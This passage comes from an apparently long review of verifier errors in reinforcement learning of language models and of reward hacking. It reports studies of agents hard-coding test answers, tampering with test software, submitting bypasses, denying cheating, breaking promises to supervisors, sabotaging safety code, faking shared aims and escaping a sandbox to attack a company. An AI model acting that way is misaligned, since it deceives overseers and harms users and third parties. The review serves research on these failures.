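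With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, such a patch passed on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5%, from an earlier version of the paper. The 22.4% figure leaves out three more tasks because comparison with the real fix showed that the attacker's only passing patches there were the correct fix. Counting those tasks would give 28.6%, almost the same as the earlier figure.

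These figures measure the share of tasks that a determined attacker can cheat, not the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. A patch can also behave differently without being wrong. For the weaker attacker, only four of the 49 tasks showed the difference on a case described in the bug report.

Ordinary attempts that pass their tests are wrong less often. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts that were then used to train a coding model, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the fixes wrong. One of the wrong fixes detected the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a stored table.

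Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the attacks, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type.

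### Proof checkers

Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects, and in 398 cases a machine could certify the defect. The versions overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate.

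Some defects make a problem impossible to solve, and others make it trivial. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A translator who overlooks this can turn a true theorem into a false one, and then no model can earn the reward. In one benchmark, a theorem was trivial to prove because its assumptions contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

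The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command called "apply?" report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### Random errors and J

The effect of errors on training is easiest to work out when they strike at random. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, whatever the responses look like. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the signal that favours correct responses comes only from the difference between the two, 0.70. For any pair of error rates, the difference is

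J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the loss of signal depends on how hard the prompt is. In a large group, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses falls from 2 to about 1.4 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and from about 4.6 to 2.0 on one that it solves 5% of the time. The drop is larger on the harder prompt because most responses are wrong, so accepting a tenth of the wrong ones greatly increases the standard deviation.

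Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for a policy that writes a wrong response with probability p:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, p shrinks towards 0, and the errors affect only how long this takes. At J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy has no tendency to improve or get worse. Below 0, the verifier favours wrong responses, and training continues until the policy produces nothing else. The Fibonacci test with the mistaken 89, which only wrong programs can pass, is an example of this last kind.

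Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out prompts rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the noisier runs did not all catch up with the clean one. For J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

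### Experiments with flipped rewards

Several groups have flipped rewards on purpose, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, close to the 75.85% it reached with clean rewards. Flipping 40% leaves J at 0.2, which was enough for Qwen to learn. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

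The effect of flipped rewards also depends on how the flips are spread. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that flipping a whole unanimous group doesn't change its advantages. If all eight rollouts fail and all eight rewards flip, the rewards are still equal, so the advantages are still zero. If only one reward flips, a wrong rollout becomes the group's only success and gets an advantage of +2.65.

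The random-reward results fit the theory least well. A reward that ignores the response has J = 0, yet Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the gain came from a side effect of clipping, from benchmark problems in the training data or from a strong starting model.

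### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

J treats the error rates as fixed. That is reasonable for random errors, where the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response, such as a full stop after the answer, and the policy can learn to produce or avoid that property. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy triggers it often enough for training to reinforce the responses that do so. The Fibonacci tests always accept the 55 program, so the error is systematic, but it affects training only if the policy sometimes writes that program.

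*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It trained two models for 500 steps with each kind of error and measured their true accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy (%) | OLMo3-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
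| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could learn to avoid them. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

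The two trigger words earned the same reward but did very different damage. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then reasoned mostly as usual. With "python", they wrote code and made up its output, so nearly every answer was wrong. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give responses containing the trigger. In further runs with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to make accuracy level off early, while common phrases with a negative one tended to make it collapse. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared during training. A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" and learned as if the verifier had no errors.

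When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. A made-up answer then received an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct sum. When the trigger always works, both receive 1, so the reward gives no incentive to answer correctly.

The initial false-positive rate was a poor predictor of the trained models' accuracy. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value, and changed it to accept only those on one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because it steadily pushed them to guess too high or too low, depending on which side it accepted.

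The broad pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows what exploitable errors can do, but because its task is simple and its triggers are artificial, it doesn't measure how common such errors are in real verifiers.

### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies naturally occurring verifier errors in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A project called MBPP+ supplies roughly a hundred extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained one set of models on the original, leaky tests and another on the extra tests instead, keeping everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before seeing the results.

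The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Each version trained on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. Zhang tested both versions on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection. Both were scored with the extra tests.

The models trained on the leaky tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the held-out tasks they finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, so the result met the criterion easily. But training raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.74 points would be at least a quarter of the gain.

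Zhang also examined all 2,821 rollouts that had earned reward on the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% contained wrong code. The others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, or because the program hit a time or memory limit. An earlier version of the audit, which had ruled out fewer of these cases, put the share of wrong code at 68.84%. Repeating the experiment with two other model families gave shares of 45.37% and 62.78%.

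In Zhang's interpretation, training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per exercise before training and recorded how many of the passing ones failed the extra tests. These results predicted which exercises would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

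GRPO gives all passing programs in a group the same advantage, so it often doesn't favor wrong programs that pass over correct ones. However, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only false positives. This didn't make false positives more common over time, perhaps because the mistakes had so little in common. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different.

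Zhang trained the other two model families for longer, 800 steps with three seeds each, and found no growth, although the test would probably have missed a four-point rise in one family. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and all the exercises were short. A larger model working on longer tasks might find a trick that works on many of them, and Zhang makes no claim about such models.

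### Errors that many prompts share

*Wrong the Same Way* suggests why such a trick would behave differently. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, begin with an idealised policy that makes the best possible trade between reward and the KL penalty. It gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Two accepted responses get the same reward, so ideal training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If the starting model writes three correct Fibonacci programs for every program that hard-codes 55, the ideal trained model does too. Training here only selects among responses the starting model could already produce, as in Zhang's interpretation.

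Real training differs because all prompts share the same parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. When the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on one prompt, training makes that answer more likely on other prompts, and when the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely.

Li and colleagues trained a very small model on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate constant. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16.0% when all 64 shared one, with large differences between runs. With a higher learning rate, or with GRPO, the shared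 error grew by 60 percentage points or more. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

The study also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers, and so would look equally good by error count. True accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

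MBPP's false positives are specific to each exercise, whereas a trick such as editing the test file works on any task. Li and colleagues propose that this difference explains why some studies find verifier errors harmless and others find runaway hacking, but nobody has measured its effect in a full-sized language model. Zhang's results also fit the explanation imperfectly, because false positives specific to single exercises should have become rarer during training, but their share stayed level.

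### Seven degraded verifiers

With real code, even a hundred extra tests can't settle whether a program is correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a task that a program can score exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features mattered. The true score rewards citing those features and penalises citing others.

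Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps using the exact score as the reward, and repeated the training with each of seven degraded versions of that score. With exact rewards, the true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

Two of the degraded verifiers did not penalise irrelevant features. The first checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. In one run, its score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, because the model had learned to pad its explanations. A typical explanation cited eight features when three mattered. The second verifier checked only how many of the relevant features the model cited. Its score ended at 0.974, while the true score was 0.692.

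A third verifier checked only whether the model output "allow" or "block". The model got this right almost immediately, so in 137 of the 150 steps every rollout in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. The model's true score drifted to 0.714.

Random noise did more damage than the flipping experiments would suggest. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the true score fell to 0.678. But with ten features, about 80% of rollouts contained at least one misreading. At a 5% chance per feature, the score still rose to 0.821.

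The remaining three verifiers were an outdated copy of the rules, a verifier that couldn't distinguish certain related features, and a language-model judge. They did little or no harm, with final scores between 0.806 and 0.875. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked the explanations correctly, and GRPO mostly uses the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that developers can predict these outcomes by testing the verifier before training. Their main measure, selection error, is the probability that the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. For the same selection error, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage. In a second software implementation, the verifier that checked only for sufficient features did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.017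 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the possible causes they tested accounted for the difference.

This is more hopeful than the finding of Egashira and colleagues that error rates measured beforehand predict little. But the explanations used to test the verifiers included padded ones, and padding was the trick the model later learned in training. A developer who hadn't thought of padding could have run a similar test and found nothing wrong.

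### Disagreements about noisy rewards

Some findings in this research seem to contradict each other because researchers use the word "noise" for different errors. Plesner and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang conclude that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi point out that Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. With those wrong references, training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. This lowered scores across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

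El Mansouri and colleagues found that purely random errors lowered performance by up to 30.7 points, although Rad and colleagues predict that training should eventually recover. Differences in the training setup explain part of this conflict. Rad and colleagues assume unlimited training without a KL penalty, while El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a penalty and without clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

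Researchers disagree about which errors to remove first. Plesner and colleagues recommend ensuring that accepted responses are correct, even if the verifier rejects more good ones. Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J, which counts both errors equally. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the better choice probably depends on the prompt. A verifier that rejects 30% of correct responses and one that accepts 30% of wrong ones both have J = 0.70 if they make no other errors. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, the average advantage gap between correct and wrong responses is about 3.8 with the first verifier and only 1.5 with the second. On a prompt that it solves 95% of the time, the two figures swap. False positives therefore do more harm than false negatives on hard problems, where most of the policy's responses are wrong.

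## Reward hacking in language models

A policy can earn more reward without doing the task better if its verifier accepts some wrong responses, but training doesn't always teach the policy to exploit this. In Zhang's experiments with short Python exercises, small models mostly repeated mistakes they already made before training. Larger models that can edit files and run commands have cheated on tasks even though they could recognize that users didn't want it. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less in tests, but this doesn't show that they have stopped optimizing for whatever scores them.

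### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by expected reward, the average a policy would earn over many rollouts. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

expected proxy reward of π′ > expected proxy reward of π

expected true reward of π′ < expected true reward of π

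Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. The two Fibonacci policies compared earlier meet this definition because switching from the first to the second raised the expected reward but made correct programs rarer.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Only one room is left out of the count, so a plan that cleans more of the counted rooms never leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

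That protection disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If it still cleans the attic every day but stops cleaning the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom on a random one day in ten, both rewards average 1.1. The proxy reward rises by 0.1 while the true reward falls by 0.9. Language models pick their tokens at random, so they resemble the robot that can act at random.

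Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are normally hackable. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The Fibonacci tests illustrate why. Suppose a correct program and a program that fails the tests each become one percentage point less likely, and the program that returns 55 becomes two points more likely. The chance of passing rises by one point, while the chance of a correct program falls by one point. The same shift is possible whenever the verifier accepts even one wrong response.

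The general proof relies on expected reward being linear. For a single prompt, expected reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability, so with three possible responses, the policies that earn a given expected reward form a straight line. If the proxy's lines aren't parallel to the true reward's lines, they cross, and from any crossing point there is a direction in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. If the lines are parallel, the two rewards either agree about every pair of policies or disagree about every pair. For tasks with many steps, the proof uses the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each situation.

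Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds among policies with close to the highest possible proxy reward, and among almost deterministic policies. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of distinct policies, such as the robot's fixed plans, but training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make that change or how much harm would follow. A verifier that wrongly accepts one response in a billion is hackable in this sense, and so are the three Fibonacci tests, though the danger they pose is very different.

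The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the true objective. In the paper's example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, but it is not a concern if training misses that policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The later *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) counts optimising a proxy as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under a reference policy.

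In Zhang's experiment, the original MBPP tests were hackable because they accepted wrong programs, yet the share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed during 400 steps of training. The theorem is still useful because it rules out the possibility that a verifier with a few small gaps is safe by design, however much a policy is trained against it. Developers still have to measure whether a policy finds those gaps.

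### One task and four submissions

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list if the length is odd, and the average of the two middle values if it is even. The verifier tests the function on three lists, [3, 1, 2], [5] and [9, 4, 7], all of odd length. Four submissions pass all three tests.

| Submission | New odd-length lists, with fresh test software | Even-length lists | What it is |
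|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list and returns the entry in the middle | Passes | Fails | Probably an honest error |
| Returns stored answers for the three test lists | Fails | Fails | Reward hack |
| Alters the test software so that it reports a pass | Fails | Fails | Reward hack by tampering |
| Sorts the list and handles both cases | Passes | Passes | Correct |

Testing on new odd-length lists is a fair way to separate the honest error from the hacks. The program that returns the middle entry works on any odd-length list, while the stored answers fail on lists they don't cover. But the test can't establish intent. A model could omit the even-length case to save effort because no test covers it, and its code would be identical to the honest mistake.

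The formal definition does not depend on intent because it compares policies, not single submissions. If training moved a policy from correct programs to middle-entry programs while its pass rate rose, that change would meet the definition even though no individual program looks like a trick. Most studies of cheating use the narrower everyday sense and count responses that exploit the check, so their rates exclude this drift.

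Tampering is a form of reward hacking in which the policy changes the process that produces the reward. Some researchers treat it as a separate problem, but Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering. For training, it matters more that the same tampering may work on many tasks, like the shared error in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, while each stored answer works on only one.

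The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts hacks by what they exploit. Some exploit surface features that raise scores, such as length or flattery. Others use shortcuts in the reasoning, such as guessing an answer and making up a derivation. A policy can also exploit a judge's blind spots or interfere with the tools and tests around it. Automatic checks remove much of the reward for flattery, but checking only the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a valid derivation.

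Reward hacking is easily confused with overfitting, in which the score drops on new problems, and with learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The reward was correct, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. If someone moves the coin, the agent still runs to the right-hand end, misses the coin and earns nothing, whereas an agent that hacks its reward earns reward it shouldn't.

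One possible wrong goal is the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, meaning whatever process scores it, and its beliefs about that grader guide its behaviour. A model can hack without being reward-seeking, for instance if it skips difficult tests out of habit, without any reasoning about why this is rewarded. A reward-seeking model can also do excellent work. If it expects the grader to test even-length lists, it will submit the correct median function, and the code will not show that it was written to satisfy the grader.

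### What the update does with a hack

Suppose that two of the three accepted programs in the earlier group of eight are hacks. All three still get an advantage of +1.29, so the two hacks together receive twice as much reinforcement as the one genuine solution.

A verifier that caught both hacks would have accepted only the correct program. The correct program's advantage would then have been +2.65, and the hacks would have received −0.38 like the other failures. Missing the hacks therefore rewards them and halves the correct program's advantage.

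### Early evidence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising heavily against an imperfect learned reward. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

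For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in true score with the formula

true gain = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when ln d = α/β − 1 and is back to zero when ln d = α/β. Between those two points d grows by a factor of about 2.7, so the KL divergence grows about 7.4 times. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

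The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments, outside language models, in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed. In one of these studies, by Pan and colleagues, optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

These results don't carry over directly to automatic checks. A learned reward model has errors almost everywhere, so a policy that moves far enough will run into some of them. A test suite may have only a few gaps, and a policy that never finds them can keep improving, as most of Zhang's models did.

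METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the setup. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating, and they showed awareness that their behaviour went against the user's intentions. At least some of these cases were therefore not honest errors, which matters for interpreting the median example. Teaching a model what the user wants may therefore not be enough to stop it from cheating.

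### How often agents cheat

Later work found the behaviour in many settings. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested frontier models in eight coding and non-coding settings, and every model exploited flaws in the instructions or scoring. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Rates vary widely, however, and the lowest exploit rate among the 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) was 0%.

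*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking rates for unusually long tasks. Agents worked on 20 large software projects, such as rewriting an existing program in another language, each estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had two to ten hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software each attempted every project five times, for 1,300 rollouts in all.

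A language-model judge helped to rate each rollout afterwards for suspicious behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had taken some step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier, and a score of at least 0.85 meant that its submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. By these measures, 13.8% of rollouts included a step towards an exploit and 10.2% ended with a bypass in the submitted work. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses, so none earned any reward.

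The audit could find only exploits that left a trace in the record or set off an alarm in the verifier, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The defences' perfect results have the same limitation, because the audit would also have missed any exploit that got past them without either sign.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 rollouts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The software around the model probably affects the rate too. In a smaller analysis of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another. A reward hacking rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup, so comparing rates across benchmarks can mislead.

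These agents were only being tested. In training, a verifier this strict would have given the bypass attempts no reward, so GRPO would have made them less common whenever another rollout in the group succeeded. A weaker verifier would have rewarded the same attempts, making them more common.

These rates are hard to measure accurately because both human inspectors and language-model judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting exploits in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted exploits, but an agent might find others.

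### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

A policy can learn hacks before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start by training it to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, and some of those solutions may contain hacks.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) studies reward hacking in a small environment where a model can either solve a maths puzzle or manipulate the test program. The environment checks both, so the researchers could tell real solutions from fake ones. Models learned to hack when as little as 1% of the imitation data contained hacks. The behaviour reappeared during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

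Hacks can affect training even when they are rare. If the policy hacked in 1% of its rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight would contain at least one hack. On a hard problem where the other seven rollouts fail, that hack would get an advantage of +2.65. The policy would rarely solve such problems legitimately, so training would have few legitimate solutions to reinforce instead.

Manipulating a test program works on many tasks, unlike the errors in Zhang's experiments, and this probably helped the hacking grow. *Countdown-Code* shows that contamination can start the spread of hacking, but because it makes this method easy to find, it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

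### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also change in ways unrelated to tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models, choosing ones with known weaknesses. In one version of the experiment, they first trained the model on invented documents describing ways to hack, and in another they described the hacks in its prompt.

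The researchers tracked six measures of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. All six got worse at about the time successful hacking passed 2% of episodes in a training step. Among other things, the model sabotaged code meant for safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers penalised hacking in a comparison run on the same environments, the measures didn't get worse.

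The comparison run makes the result persuasive. Both runs used the same coding tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain the change. The invented documents also didn't make the model misaligned before reinforcement learning started. But the researchers gave the model a head start in hacking, so we can't infer from the study how often a normal training run would reach that point. The hacks were also blatant, and a model that learned only to write median functions that just return the list's middle entry might not change in the same way.

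Further training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on some agentic tasks. A developer who relied only on the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

### Rates in late 2026

In the best public comparison, the newest models cheat far less than many of their rivals. The comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. It includes a benchmark of agents carrying out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same benchmark, and the table combines both sets of results.

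| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Of the 20 models in the benchmark, the seven with the lowest reward hacking rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the data don't reliably rank the best models. The gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

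Gray Swan counts more things as reward hacking than the formal definition does. Besides tampering with the scorer, it includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a file another team was still using. This broader definition is closer to what a customer would care about, but it makes Gray Swan's rates hard to compare with those from *SWE-Marathon*.

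The company keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other evidence from the same year is less reassuring. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. By November, OpenAI's models had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. The models may have improved that much in five months, or very hard tests may bring out cheating that ordinary tasks don't. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking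 in AI* that models may cheat more severely when stuck or when easier paths are blocked.

### Less visible cheating and reward-seeking

Training could reduce cheating by making a model care more about what the user wants, or by teaching it that graders now punish cheating. The model would behave the same either way in tests where cheating would be punished. Researchers would have to change what the model believes about its grader to find out which effect the training had.

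Højmark and colleagues did this with several stages, or checkpoints, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 was told that a grader and a user wanted different things, treated this as a test and followed the user. So the researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established fact.

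Each experiment used two copies of the same checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. If both copies then write the same style of code, their beliefs about the grader and the other authority have no net effect. If each copy uses the style it learned the grader prefers, the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

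Across 14 coding evaluations, the models followed the grader over other authorities more often as training went on. Their choices changed little when the other authorities conflicted with each other, so the models weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite.

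| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluation limited to that condition would have favoured the checkpoint whose honesty depended more on the grader. This is the best evidence that a low rate of misbehaviour can accompany strong reward-seeking.

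The experiment also links reward-seeking to hacking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat by modifying unit tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, not how much it reasons about the grader. A model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Awareness alone isn't reward-seeking, since a model might notice the grader and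 still do what the user wants.

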